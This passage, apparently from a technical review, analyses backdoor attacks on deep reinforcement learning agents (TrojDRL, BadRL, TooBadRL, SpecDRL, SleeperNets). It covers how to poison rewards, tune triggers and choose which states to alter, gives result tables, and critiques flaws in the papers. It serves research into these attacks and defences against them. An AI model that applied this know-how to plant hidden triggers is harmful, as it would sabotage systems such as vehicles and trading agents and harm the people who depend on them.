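The same network has to play well on clean screens and badly on triggered ones. It can do both because the trigger never appears in ordinary play. Kiourti and colleagues put TrojDRL's grey square in a part of the image that has no bearing on play. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, points out that the square does not occur in the original game. The agent therefore never receives a true reward that contradicts the false ones. If it did, the network would get mixed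 evidence about what to do when the square appears.

The false rewards can still affect clean states through the returns. A poisoned reward counts towards the return of every earlier step in the same stretch, discounted by 0.99 per step. In a stretch of five steps, it affects two earlier steps on average. If one step in 4,000 is poisoned, about 0.05% of all steps are affected this way, and the effect on the critic is tiny compared with that of the true rewards. According to the 2020 paper, the ball returns to the paddle roughly every 20 states, so if each trip breaks one brick, the agent collects about 200 true rewards for every false one.

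An adversary who poisons much more data to make the backdoor more reliable may keep the agent from learning its task. When Kiourti and colleagues poisoned a million training steps, or 1.25%, the agent failed to learn Breakout at all. By the same rough count, it would have received one false reward for every four true ones. The researchers put the limit at around 1% of the training steps.

The attack on Breakout also depended on timing. With 20,000 poisoned steps, it worked when they were spread evenly over training, but failed when Kiourti and colleagues put them all at the start, in the middle or at the end. They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that consecutive steps affect far fewer updates. At 160 transitions per update, 20,000 consecutive steps fill only 125 updates, while evenly spread steps fall into 20,000 different ones. Each update changes the weights only a little,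 so 125 may not be enough to build a new response. After the early and middle attacks, the network also trained on tens of millions of clean steps, during which it could have lost what it had learned about the square.

Kiourti and colleagues measured how long each Breakout agent survived without the trigger, starting from a random state. A clean agent lasted 613 states on average before losing a life, while the agents with the strong, weak and untargeted backdoors lasted 660, 621 and 741. These averages show no sign of damage, but the standard deviations range from 364 to 549 states, so the figures alone could not rule out a moderate loss. Kiourti and colleagues also report that the backdoored agents' scores during training matched those of normally trained agents when no trigger was present.

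### Results on Atari games

The 2019 experiments covered the games Breakout, Pong, Q*bert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. In the targeted attacks, poisoning 20,000 states was enough to make agents take the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. Normally trained agents nearly always spread their choices over several actions.

Taking the target action does not always hurt the agent, so Kiourti and colleagues also measured the time to failure. They started from a random state, kept the trigger on the screen and counted the states until the agent lost a life. In Breakout, this took 24 states on average after the strong attack, 26 after the weak attack and 20 after the untargeted one. A clean agent shown the same trigger lasted 723 states. The ball takes about 20 states to return to the paddle, so the backdoored agents typically missed it on its first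 or second return.

The 2020 paper repeats this test on five games and also reports the points the agent scored before it lost a life. The table gives the average number of states with the trigger present, followed by the points in brackets.

| Game | Strong attack | Weak attack | Untargeted attack | Clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 (1) | 27 (1) | 32 (2) | 822 (250) |
| Q*bert | 34 (70) | 35 (658) | 68 (965) | 570 (7,890) |
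| Seaquest | 33 (10) | 40 (7) | 124 (32) | 274 (220) |
| Space Invaders | 75 (2) | 140 (13) | 102 (50) | 221 (161) |
| Crazy Climber | 423 (0) | 483 (0) | 446 (0) | 664 (13,870) |

In Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, the weak attack made the agent fail almost as fast as the strong one did. The one-step calculation predicts this for Breakout, which has four actions. In Space Invaders the weak attack took nearly twice as long, but the results varied so much (standard deviations of 94 and 93 states) that the difference may mean little. Kiourti and colleagues describe the untargeted attack as equally effective, but in Seaquest it needed three to four times as many triggered states as the targeted attacks, perhaps because an agent that moves at random will sometimes make the right move by accident.

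In Crazy Climber, the backdoor stopped agents from making progress but did not kill them quickly, so the scores are needed to show its effect. Agents with the trigger in view lost a life only somewhat sooner than a clean agent, again with very large variation. But they gained no points in that time, while the clean agent gained almost 14,000.

These tests keep the trigger on the screen until the agent fails, so they do not measure how much damage a brief appearance would do. In Breakout it would often do none, since the agent could move back. When measuring scores, Kiourti and colleagues also removed the trigger for about two states at the start of the game and after each lost life so that the agent could restart play. An agent that only moved right would never launch the ball.

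In the 2019 paper, smaller trigger patches required more poisoning during training. A smaller patch changes fewer of the network's inputs, so each poisoned step probably gives the first layer a weaker signal. An adversary who wants a trigger that is harder to notice once the agent is deployed would then have to tamper with more of the data, which could make the attack easier to detect during training.

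### What TrojDRL left open

All of these agents chose from a short list of discrete actions, so the adversary only had to check whether a = a⁺. With continuous actions, the agent would almost never choose the exact target, and the weak adversary would record −1 nearly every time. The learning algorithm could handle continuous actions, since Mnih and colleagues had already used their version of it for continuous motor control. Kiourti and colleagues thought that agents with continuous actions could probably be backdoored too, but had not demonstrated it. When Rathbun and colleagues later attacked such agents, they tried to bring the agent's action as close as possible to the target and no longer required an exact match.

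Kiourti and colleagues also didn't prove that the attack must work. Their argument about advantages is sound for a single step, but it doesn't establish how large the false rewards need to be when later rewards compete with them, or how many poisoned steps a task requires. They settled on 20,000 steps by experiment, in games where all rewards lie between −1 and 1. They tested only actor-critic algorithms on Atari games. Later retests of the weak version on other tasks had mixed results.

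TrojDRL also uses a simple schedule. It selects the steps to poison before training and treats every state alike, whether the ball is about to reach the paddle or has just left it. Kiourti and colleagues planned to study attacks timed according to the agent's learning progress, but warned that evaluating the agent during training could require considerable extra computation.

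## Which transitions are worth altering?

TrojDRL alters steps at regular intervals, so many of them fall at moments when the target action does no harm. In Breakout, an agent that moves the wrong way just after the ball has left the paddle still has about 20 steps to get back. Cui, Han and colleagues argue in *BadRL* (2024) that such steps are wasted. Altering them during training disturbs the policy and raises the risk of detection for little gain, and showing the trigger at a harmless moment after deployment exposes the adversary without any benefit. In their attack, BadRL, the adversary first works out where the target action would do the most harm.

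### The attack value

The attack value of a state is the return that the agent loses by taking the target action there instead of the best one:

attack value(s) = Q∗(s, π∗(s)) − Q∗(s, a⁺)

Here π∗ is the best possible policy for the clean task, and Q∗(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing perfectly afterwards. The formula therefore measures the damage from a single wrong action, after which the agent recovers as well as it can. It doesn't measure the effect of a trigger that stays on the screen.

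The adversary doesn't know Q∗, but Cui and colleagues assume that it can practise in a simulator of the task for as long as it likes and estimate Q∗ from the results. It then follows these steps while the victim trains:

1. It picks a source action and a target action, such as "left" and "right", and ignores any state in which its own trained policy would not take the source action.
2. It computes the attack value of each remaining state and adds it to a list of all the values so far.
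3. If the new value is in the top k% of the list and the budget allows, it adds the trigger to the state.
4. It then alternates forced actions as in TrojDRL, recording +η for the target action and −η for any other. A weaker version doesn't force actions.

η is the smallest positive reward that the task gives, rather than the 1 that TrojDRL used in every game. This keeps the false rewards closer to the true ones.

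The choice of target action also matters. If the target is nearly as good as the best action in every state, no state has a high attack value, so the attacker gains little by choosing among them.

### Three states and a budget of one

Suppose the target action is "right", moving left is a best action in all three states below, and the adversary may alter only one of them. As before, a brick is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and rewards after the first brick don't count.

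| State | Q∗ of moving left | Q∗ of moving right | Attack value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball has just left the paddle and will break its next brick in 20 steps | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| The ball is falling, and a move to the right halves the chance of saving it; the brick is 4 steps away | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The ball is about to land to the left of the paddle; the brick is 2 steps away | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

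The adversary should alter the third state. Picking one of the three states at random would give an average attack value of 0.38, less than half that of the third state.

In a real attack, however, the states arrive one at a time, and BadRL is an inner-loop attack, so the adversary has to decide on each state before seeing the rest. If the three states arrived in the order of the table, the rule would use the whole budget on the harmless first one, because the first value added to an empty list is always the highest so far. The mistake matters less in a long training run, where the list soon contains thousands of values.

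The pseudocode also checks the share of altered steps continuously, so that it never stays above the limit for long. A limit of 0.003% allows about one altered step in every 33,000. Spacing out the altered steps probably helps the attack, since Kiourti and colleagues found that TrojDRL failed on Breakout when they bunched them together.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), on backdoors in the programs that control mobile networks, gives a simpler form of the rule. The adversary alters a step whenever the gap between the highest Q value and the target action's Q value exceeds a fixed threshold. This avoids the problem of the first state, but the adversary must know in advance what counts as a large gap in that task.

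### A trigger that training does not erase

With one altered step in 33,000, the agent trains almost entirely on clean steps, which can erase what it learned about the trigger. Each transition pushes the network's weights in a direction given by its gradient. In a network with two weights, for example, learning the game might push them by (2, 1). If using a white patch as the trigger pushes them by (−2, 1), the two pushes conflict on the first weight, and each clean update undoes part of the backdoor. If a different patch pushes them by (1, 2), clean updates move both weights the way the backdoor requires.

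Cui and colleagues search for triggers of the second kind. They start from a random pattern and compute the gradients for each targeted state with and without it. They then adjust the pattern to maximise the mutual information between the two sets of gradients, which measures how much can be learned about one set from the other. They explain that the triggers work because the two sets point in the same direction, but the formula doesn't strictly guarantee this, since mutual information would be just as high if they always pointed in exactly opposite directions.

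The triggers are described as specific to each state, but the pseudocode takes a single pattern as input, and the search fits that pattern to the targeted states as a group. The trigger is perhaps better described as tailored to the kind of state in which the adversary will use it.

BadRL-CE, a version built for comparison, uses a more obvious search. It looks for a pattern that makes the current network choose the target action immediately, using cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error. But the network keeps changing, so a pattern that works now may not work after another thousand updates.

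### Results on four Atari games

Cui and colleagues compared BadRL with BadRL-CE and TrojDRL on four games, altering 0.003% of the training steps in Pong and Breakout and 0.002% in the other two. They trained each agent with five random seeds and played 30 episodes per seed. "Score lost" in the table is the drop in score with the trigger in use, relative to a normally trained agent.

| Game | Success, BadRL | Success, BadRL-CE | Success, TrojDRL | Score lost, BadRL | Score lost, BadRL-CE | Score lost, TrojDRL |
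|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 59.3% | 87.8% |
| Breakout | 100% | 0.4% | 26.8% | 84.9% | 20.1% | 3.1% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 100% | 35.3% | 75.9% | 58.1% | 5.4% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 89.7% | 15.9% | 76.1% | 49.7% | 32.6% |

Without the trigger, the BadRL agents kept between 94% and 100% of a normal agent's score, compared with 78% to 99% for TrojDRL. After deployment in Breakout, the adversary showed the trigger in only 0.47% of states, yet the agent lost most of its score. This is good evidence that a few well-timed wrong moves are enough to ruin a game.

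Cui and colleagues say that BadRL requires about a tenth of the poisoning that TrojDRL does, though their figures of 0.003% and 0.025% make it about an eighth. They ran both attacks at the lower rate, where TrojDRL scored 26.8% in Breakout, roughly what an agent choosing among four actions at random would score. This shows that TrojDRL fails with so little poisoned data, but Kiourti and colleagues had reported 99% to 100% at its usual rate.

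Cui and colleagues also report that BadRL needed half as many triggers as TrojDRL after deployment, but this ratio comes largely from their setup. They had set TrojDRL to show the trigger in consecutive states until it had used twice as many triggers as BadRL or the game ended.

The total number of altered steps is also unclear. Their Breakout curves run to 110,000 training steps, with full success from 30,000 onwards. If these were single steps of play, 0.003% would be about three altered steps in the whole run, so the curves probably count something larger, such as network updates.

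### How much does the choice of state contribute?

BadRL changes both the states and the trigger. Cui and colleagues tested two weakened versions on Breakout, one without forced actions and one without the tuned trigger. For the second, they used a randomly shaped patch and found its position and colour by a simple search. Each cell gives the success rate, with the benign return in brackets as a share of a normal agent's.

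| Version | 0.003% of steps altered | 0.03% | 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% (100%) | 100% (97%) | 100% (24%) |
| No forced actions | 88% (99%) | 82% (96%) | 100% (53%) |
| No tuned trigger | 4% (98%) | 93% (84%) | 100% (0.2%) |

At the lowest rate, nearly all of the attack's success depends on the tuned trigger. With an ordinary patch, choosing the best states achieved almost nothing, and the adversary had to alter ten times as much data to raise the success rate above 90%. The 0.003% figure is therefore due to the tuned trigger at least as much as to the attack value. Rathbun and colleagues later retested BadRL with a fixed trigger, so their results apply to the weaker version.

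The last column shows a drawback of concentrating on important states. At 0.3%, all three versions badly damaged ordinary play, while Kiourti and colleagues put TrojDRL's limit at around 1%. The set-ups differ, but a lower limit would make sense because false rewards at the decisive moments of a game interfere with what the agent most needs to learn. The damage was worse when the adversary also forced wrong moves.

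### What the adversary has to pay

BadRL requires the adversary to have a copy of the task, which is easy to get for an Atari game. For a self-driving system, Cui and colleagues suggest that the adversary could collect driving data with its own vehicles in similar areas, which is much harder. They also assume that the adversary's value estimates are accurate, but errors in those estimates would lead it to choose the wrong states.

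The adversary also needs gradients to tune the trigger, yet Cui and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, with an adversary who doesn't know which learning algorithm the victim uses. Both can be true only if the adversary tunes the trigger on its own network and the trigger then works on the victim's. Cui and colleagues don't report testing whether it does.

BadRL is also harder to carry out after deployment. Its adversary has to watch the agent's observations as they arrive, estimate the value of each one and add the trigger within a single step, whereas TrojDRL's adversary can put the square on the screen and leave it there. BadRL needs fewer triggers because its adversary has much better access at the time of use.

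### Picking the trigger by its influence

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, go further by choosing the trigger in three stages. In most of their tasks, the state is a short list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and the trigger sets one of them to a particular value. The adversary has to decide when to start, which number to change and what to change it to.

The adversary starts poisoning only once the agent performs well. In a trial on Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, poisoning from the first step quickly raised the attack's success rate but kept normal performance near zero throughout training. The adversary therefore evaluates the agent at intervals, compares the latest scores with the previous ones using a statistical test for paired samples, and begins if it finds no significant improvement. This is a weak test of whether learning has finished. With windows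 of five evaluations, which Li and colleagues give as an example, the test can detect an improvement at the 5% level only if all five scores went up, so an agent that improved in four of the five would count as finished.

Li and colleagues choose which number to change using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Suppose a cart has to balance a pole, and the state consists of the pole's angle and the cart's position. When both numbers are replaced by their averages, the policy pushes right with probability 0.5. Restoring only the angle raises this to 0.8, restoring only the position raises it to 0.6, and restoring both raises it to 1. The angle adds 0.3 if it is restored first and 0.4 if it is restored second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The position adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its value is 0.15. The adversary repeats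 this over many states, averages the absolute Shapley values for each number, and changes the number with the highest average, which in this example is the angle. Real states have too many combinations to try them all, so Li and colleagues estimate the values from a sample.

Finally, to find the new value, the adversary starts in the middle of the permitted range and follows the policy network's gradient towards the value that makes the target action most likely. For discrete actions, this is essentially the search that failed for BadRL-CE in Breakout. It may work better here because the adversary waits until the policy has settled. The best value seems to change little after that, since repeating the search up to 100 times during the attack raised the combined score, which averages success and normal performance, by at most 0.2 percentage points.

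The choice of value made a large difference. On four tasks with agents trained with PPO, the combined score was 97% to nearly 100% with the optimised value, 51% to 90% with an average or middle value, and 16% to 29% with a random one. Changing every number in the state instead of only the most influential one gave no overall gain. On a two-legged walking robot, this change raised the success rate from 98% to nearly 100% but lowered normal performance from 98% to 93%.

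Choosing a trigger this way makes a backdoor harder to distinguish from an adversarial example. The adversary looks for a value that already pushes a cleanly trained agent towards the target action, so some of the attack's success may not come from the poisoned data.

Li and colleagues' method also has the same access problem as BadRL. They assume an adversary who doesn't know the structure of the agent's network, but the search for the value backpropagates through that network.

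### TooBadRL's results

The main comparison covers nine simulated control tasks and three learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and TRPO). A2C is closely related to the algorithm that TrojDRL attacked, and TRPO strictly limits how far each update can change the policy. The table gives the success rate averaged over the three algorithms, with normal performance in brackets.

| Task | TooBadRL | BadRL | TrojDRL |
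|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 87% (94%) | 84% (92%) | 82% (90%) |
| Acrobot | 83% (90%) | 80% (94%) | 40% (94%) |
| MountainCar | 87% (74%) | 65% (70%) | 69% (33%) |
| Pendulum | 76% (86%) | 66% (72%) | 65% (76%) |
| LunarLander | 71% (87%) | 61% (86%) | 17% (88%) |
| BipedalWalker | 74% (80%) | 60% (88%) | 48% (85%) |
| Hopper | 79% (85%) | 54% (86%) | 77% (52%) |
| Reacher | 75% (81%) | 53% (89%) | 75% (78%) |
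| Half-Cheetah | 73% (73%) | 51% (88%) | 75% (50%) |

TooBadRL succeeded more often than BadRL on every task. It had no lead over TrojDRL on two of the three robots in the last rows, although TrojDRL reduced normal performance more on those two. For Half-Cheetah, Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 83%, but their figures for the three algorithms average 73%.

The learning algorithm mattered about as much as the attack. TooBadRL's success rates ranged from 87% to 100% with PPO, but only from 54% to 74% with A2C.

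Some of the combined scores are also wrong. Li and colleagues define the score as the harmonic mean of success rate and normal performance, which is low if either one is low. For TrojDRL on LunarLander with A2C, they list a success rate of 3.8% and normal performance of 70.3%. The combined score should be at most 7.2%, but they report 20.9%. The 99.94% "success rate" given for Acrobot in the paper's introduction is a combined score from a smaller experiment. In the main comparison, the success rate on Acrobot with PPO is 94.8%.

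The comparison doesn't list the share of transitions altered, so it can't show whether a better trigger lets the adversary alter fewer of them. BadRL's results on Breakout remain the more direct evidence for that.

### Picking steps from the recorded episode

An adversary who waits until the episode is over can judge the importance of each step from the record. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, introduces an attack called SpecDRL that selects time steps by two quantities. The return-to-go is the total reward from a given step to the end of the episode. The temporal-difference error is the gap between what the critic expected and what it expects one step later:

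r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. In the running example, the ball is falling to the left of the paddle and V(s) is 0.648. If the agent moves left, the brick is one step away in the next state, which is worth 0.9, and the error is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.648 = 0.162. If the agent moves right, the ball is lost and the error is −0.648. Just after the ball leaves the paddle, no move changes the agent's prospects much, and the error is close to zero. Large errors therefore point to many of the same moments as large attack values, but the adversary can find them without a simulator of the task.

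Both signals can be misleading. The critic's estimates are poor early in training, so the error can be large at unimportant steps. The return-to-go tends to be higher near the start of an episode simply because more of the game is left.

TooBadRL puts the trigger in the number that affects the policy most, while SpecDRL puts it in the parts of the state to which the agent is least sensitive. An influential number makes the trigger easier to learn, because the agent already reacts to it. But the agent also relies on that number for ordinary play, so tampering with it may do more harm to normal performance. On 12 Atari games, SpecDRL reached nearly 100% attack success and kept normal performance. It also adjusts the false rewards to fit the surrounding values, so we can't tell from this result alone how much the choice of steps or the hidden trigger contributed.

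Other attacks also select which transitions to alter. In Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues look for actions with high estimated returns. CS-GBA, an attack on recorded datasets, uses its own selection rule.

### Are the costliest states the hardest to teach?

A high attack value also gives the agent more reason not to learn the target action, because the later rewards stay true. If the false rewards are +c and −c, and the target action loses L in later rewards compared with the best action, the altered data favour the target action only if

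2c > L

In the three Breakout states, the game gives no reward on the altered step itself, so L equals the attack value. With c = 1, the target action's return is higher by 2 in the first state, 1.67 in the second and 1.19 in the third. BadRL picks the state with the smallest margin. Suppose a missed ball also ended the game and lost the agent later bricks, so that the save was worth 2.5 in total. The recorded return would then be 1 for moving right and −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 for moving left, and the agent would learn to save the ball even with the trigger on the screen.

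Cui and colleagues prove that a suitable altered task exists whenever the trigger never occurs naturally and each targeted state has a single best action. In the proof, they swap the effects of two actions, so that the target action does what the best action used to do in that state. In Breakout, if moving left was best, "right" would move the paddle left whenever the trigger was on the screen, making "right" the best action. BadRL instead changes rewards and sometimes forces an action, so the proof doesn't show that its rewards are large enough to have the same effect.

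The Breakout experiments suggest that the tension is real. With an ordinary patch and 0.003% of steps altered, the agent took the target action only 4% of the time, far below the 25% expected from random choice. In states chosen because a particular move is vital, a good agent makes that move rather than the target action. The attack without forced actions also did worse than the full attack at the two lower rates, as expected if the agent rarely tried the target action on its own.

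Even so, the full attack succeeded every time in all four games. One likely reason is that the network doesn't learn a separate answer for every state. If the tuned trigger pushes the network strongly towards the target action, that effect can carry over to states where the rewards alone would not have been enough to make it choose that action.

It is unclear whether the adversary should train the backdoor in the same states where it plans to use it. It could teach the target action in harmless states, where the agent has little to lose, and show the trigger only at decisive moments after deployment. TrojDRL's altered steps fall mostly in harmless states, but its results don't settle this because the trigger stayed on the screen during testing, so the paddle had usually been moving right for a while before the ball came down. Cui and colleagues' weakened versions don't settle it either, because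 they all keep the rule for choosing states. A direct test would compare two attacks with the same tuned trigger and budget, one training on random states and the other on states where the agent has much to lose, and show both agents the trigger just before the ball lands.

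## Why do fixed backdoor rewards fail in some tasks?

With fixed rewards of +c and −c, the agent learns the target action in a triggered state only if 2c is greater than L, the later reward the agent loses by taking that action. A larger c meets this condition in more tasks, but in *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues prove that for any c and any poisoning rate, there is a task in which the attack fails. They call the use of fixed rewards static reward poisoning. TrojDRL, BadRL and the grid-world attack of Yang and colleagues all use it.

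The proof relies on two small tasks. In one, the agent has an incentive to ignore the trigger. In the other, it learns the backdoor but becomes worse at its intended task.

### A target action that ends the game

The first task, which we'll call the survival task, begins in a state with two actions. The target action ends the game with no reward, and the other leads to a state called "Survive", where the agent stays forever and earns c at every step, whatever it does.

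Suppose the trigger appears in the starting state. If the agent takes the target action, it receives the backdoor reward c and the game ends, so its return is c. If it takes the other action, it receives −c and then earns c at every later step. The trigger may appear again in Survive, but an agent that takes the target action there still gets c, so the poisoning rate makes no difference.

Rathbun and colleagues put the return of the other action at

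c/(1 − γ) − c

With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, ignoring the trigger gives the agent a return of 9, compared with 1 for taking the target action.

The proof contains a small error because it doesn't discount the first reward in Survive, which arrives one step after the penalty. With the discount included, the return is c/(1 − γ) − 2c, or 8 in the example. The attack then fails when γ is above 2/3, not 1/2 as the paper states. The conclusion still holds because it needs only one discount factor at which the attack fails. TrojDRL's experiments used 0.99, which is above both thresholds.

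### A slow route that pays more

In the two-route task, the target action leads from the start to a fast route with two states, and the other action leads to a slow route with three. Both routes end with a true reward of c. Without poisoning, the fast route is worth γ²c and the slow one γ³c. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, these values are 0.81 and 0.729, so the agent should take the fast route.

An agent that has learned the backdoor earns c in every triggered state, so each extra state on the route is another chance to collect that reward. If the trigger appears with probability β at each step, the returns from an ordinary, untriggered start become:

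- fast: γβc + γ²c
- slow: γβc + γ²βc + γ³c

With β = 0.2, the fast route is worth 0.99 and the slow route 1.07. The slow route is worth more whenever γ > 1 − β. The agent will still take it after deployment, when there is no trigger and no backdoor reward, so the attack has damaged its ordinary play.

At the poisoning rates of real attacks, this condition looks hard to meet. With β = 0.03%, γ would have to be above 0.9997. But the calculation assumes that the backdoor reward is no larger than the reward for finishing. If finishing pays 1 and the adversary chooses c separately, the slow route wins when

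γβc > (1 − γ)(1 − β)

With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.5%, any c above about 2 is enough.

The survival task, by contrast, needs a large c. If Survive gives a reward of 1 per step, then with the same γ and β, c must exceed about 65 before the target action becomes worthwhile. A single task could easily contain both a long-term loss in one place and a choice of routes in another. A fixed c large enough to offset the loss would then be too large for the choice of routes.

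### Cancelling what comes later

Fixed rewards fail in the survival task because the true later rewards are still part of the return. Rathbun and colleagues remove their influence by subtracting them in advance. If the agent takes action a in a triggered state and the next state is s′, the adversary records

- 1 − γV(s′) if a = a⁺
- 0 − γV(s′) otherwise

The agent then collects γV(s′) on average, which cancels the subtraction, so its expected return is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. This is called dynamic reward poisoning because the recorded reward depends on the value of the next state.

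Suppose the target action leads to a state worth 50 and the best other action leads to a state worth 100, with γ = 0.9.

| | Target action | Best other action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward, c = 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Discounted value of the next state | 45 | 90 |
| Return with the fixed reward | 46 | 89 |
| Dynamic reward | −44 | −90 |
| Discounted value of the next state | 45 | 90 |
| Return with the dynamic reward | 1 | 0 |

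With fixed rewards, the adversary would need a c above 22.5 to close the gap of 45. With dynamic rewards, the target action has the highest return by 1, however much the agent stands to lose. The recorded reward for the target action is −44, but training still makes the action more likely because the algorithm compares returns and every other action has a lower return.

### Correcting the reward one step earlier

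Cancelling future rewards creates a new problem. The state in the example is worth 90 to an agent that plays well, but at most 1 with the trigger in it. An earlier action that led there would look much worse than it is, so the agent might learn to avoid a good position.

To prevent this, the adversary also changes the reward of the step before. If the true reward of that step was r, the recorded reward becomes

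r − γV(δ(s)) + γV(s)

This correction subtracts the value of the triggered state and adds the value of the clean one. Suppose r = 0 and the agent currently takes the target action in triggered states a quarter of the time, so V(δ(s)) = 0.25. The corrected reward is 0 − 0.225 + 81 = 80.775. Adding the 0.225 expected from the triggered state gives 81, the value the earlier action would have had without poisoning.

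The same correction fixes the problem in the two-route task. Reaching a triggered state no longer adds to the agent's return, so the agent gains nothing by taking a longer route.

### What the proofs establish

Two lemmas give the general form of these cancellations. The first is that the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the policy takes the target action there. The second is that, under any policy, every clean state has the same value in the poisoned task as in the true one.

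The proof of the second lemma compares the poisoned value of a state with its true value. Once the correction has cancelled the effect of the triggered states, the difference between them equals γ times the average difference in the states that follow. If the largest difference in any state were 5 and γ were 0.9, that difference could be no more than 4.5, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out every number except 0. Rathbun and colleagues make this argument with matrices and eigenvalues, and give a separate proof for tasks of fixed length.

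Two theorems follow. A policy is optimal in the poisoned task's triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there, and it is optimal in the clean states if and only if it is optimal in the true task. A learner that solves the poisoned task perfectly therefore achieves both of the adversary's aims.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The trigger never occurs in the clean task, though Rathbun and colleagues say that an attack can still work if triggered states are rare enough there during training.
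- The trigger is invertible, meaning that two different clean states never look the same once the trigger is in them. A patch that covers the ball would break this rule. The adversary never has to undo the trigger in practice, since it always sees the clean state first.
- The adversary knows the value of every state under the agent's current policy. These values change as the agent learns, so it has to keep recomputing the rewards.
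- The victim's algorithm finds an optimal policy. Deep reinforcement learning offers no such assurance. A network with limited training may stop short of it, and what it learns about triggered screens can affect how it treats clean ones.

The theorems therefore show that the behaviour the attacker wants is optimal under the altered data, but they don't establish how many altered steps a real network needs to learn it.

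### The SleeperNets algorithm

SleeperNets approximates these rewards from recorded play, which is why it is an outer-loop attack:

1. The agent plays a complete episode without any trigger.
2. The adversary picks a random share β of the steps.
3. For each chosen step, it estimates the value of that state and of the next one by adding up the discounted rewards that in fact followed.
4. It adds the trigger to the recorded state, replaces the reward, and corrects the reward of the step before.
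5. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the altered record as usual.

A value estimated from one episode can be far off, because the agent may have been lucky or unlucky, but it is right on average. The cancellation can be exact in that episode's data, because the adversary subtracts the same rewards that the algorithm later adds up. It is only approximate for PPO, which replaces some of those rewards with its critic's estimates.

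The practical version differs from the theory in two ways. It uses +c and −c in place of 1 and 0, and it multiplies the subtracted value by a weight α between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the adversary cancels the later rewards completely. With α = 0, the triggered step gets a fixed reward, as in TrojDRL. The target action wins if

2c > (1 − α)L

In the example with states worth 50 and 100, c must be above 22.5 when α = 0 and above 11.25 when α = 0.5. When α = 1, any positive c is enough. Rathbun and colleagues introduced α because very large rewards might make it harder for the network to generalise.

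The printed algorithm doesn't quite match the theory. When it corrects the earlier step, it subtracts γ times the altered reward, whereas the formula subtracts γ times the value of the triggered state. In the example, if the agent took the best other action, the printed version would make the earlier action's value appear to be 162 instead of 81. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, but the paper doesn't make clear which version the experiments used.

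Because the agent never sees the trigger while it plays, SleeperNets depends on ordinary play for its examples of the target action.

### Tests on six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on agents trained with PPO, using three random seeds for each setting. Breakout and Q*bert served to check the earlier results. The other four tasks were new to this kind of attack:

- In Highway Merge, a car has to move left to make room for a vehicle entering the road. The target action is to merge right.
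- In Safety Car, a simulated robot car drives to a goal and senses obstacles with 16 lidar beams. The trigger makes four beams report a vase in front, behind, left and right at once. The task contains only one vase, so this reading can't occur naturally. The target action is to accelerate.
- In Car Racing, the target action is to turn right, which easily makes the car spin out, especially in a left-hand bend.
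- In the bitcoin task, the agent trades on daily prices from 2020 to 2024, a period in which the price rose steeply. The target action is to bet everything on a fall.

They compared it with a version of TrojDRL that doesn't force actions and a version of BadRL that uses a hand-made trigger. Each cell in the table gives the success rate, followed in brackets by the benign return as a share of an unpoisoned agent's return.

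| Task | Maximum poisoning rate | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% (99.0%) | 57.2% (91.4%) | 0.2% (100%) |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% (96.5%) | 86.7% (81.3%) | 70.6% (83.6%) |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% (97.0%) | 73.0% (26.6%) | 44.1% (98.1%) |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% (100%) | 97.5% (100%) | 38.8% (100%) |
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% (100%) | 99.8% (97.7%) | 99.3% (84.4%) |
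| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% (100%) | 98.4% (100%) | 47.2% (100%) |

SleeperNets succeeded every time on every task. TrojDRL nearly matched it on the two Atari games and in bitcoin trading, so fixed rewards are often good enough. Rathbun and colleagues found the Atari games highly susceptible to backdoors in general, which suggests that the near-perfect scores in the earlier papers were partly due to the choice of games.

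Fixed rewards fail in both ways on Car Racing. With c = 5, TrojDRL's agent kept 96.2% of its return, but the attack succeeded only 18.1% of the time. With c = 10, the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time, but the agent kept only 26.6% of its return. The 73.0% is an average over three runs, and given its standard deviation of 46.7 points, two of them must have reached nearly 100% and the third about 19%.

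The values of c also had to suit the task. For each task, Rathbun and colleagues looked for the range in which TrojDRL and BadRL had some success without seriously harming the agent's ordinary performance. This range was 0.05 to 0.1 for bitcoin trading and 30 to 40 for Highway Merge. An adversary using fixed rewards would have to find the range by trial and error or know the scale of the task's rewards beforehand.

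Some of the smaller differences in the table mean little. The benign returns in Safety Car have standard deviations of 25 to 39 points, so the gap between 96.5% and 81.3% could be chance. For each attack, the table shows the best result among the settings tried. Rathbun and colleagues usually tried two values of c and three of α for SleeperNets, but had only the two values of c to vary for the other attacks. Other SleeperNets settings had benign returns as low as 73.6% in Safety Car.

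### How much do the dynamic rewards contribute?

The best test is to vary α, since α = 0 switches off the subtraction in triggered states. SleeperNets reached 100% success at every setting in Breakout and Safety Car. In Q*bert and bitcoin trading, success fell clearly below 100% at only one setting each. The two driving tasks were more sensitive to α.

| Task | c | Success, α = 0 | Success, α = 0.5 | Success, α = 1 |
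|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 5 | 23.2% | 29.1% | 97.1% |
| Car Racing | 10 | 22.3% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Highway Merge | 5 | 28.5% | 33.1% | 33.5% |
| Highway Merge | 10 | 83.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |

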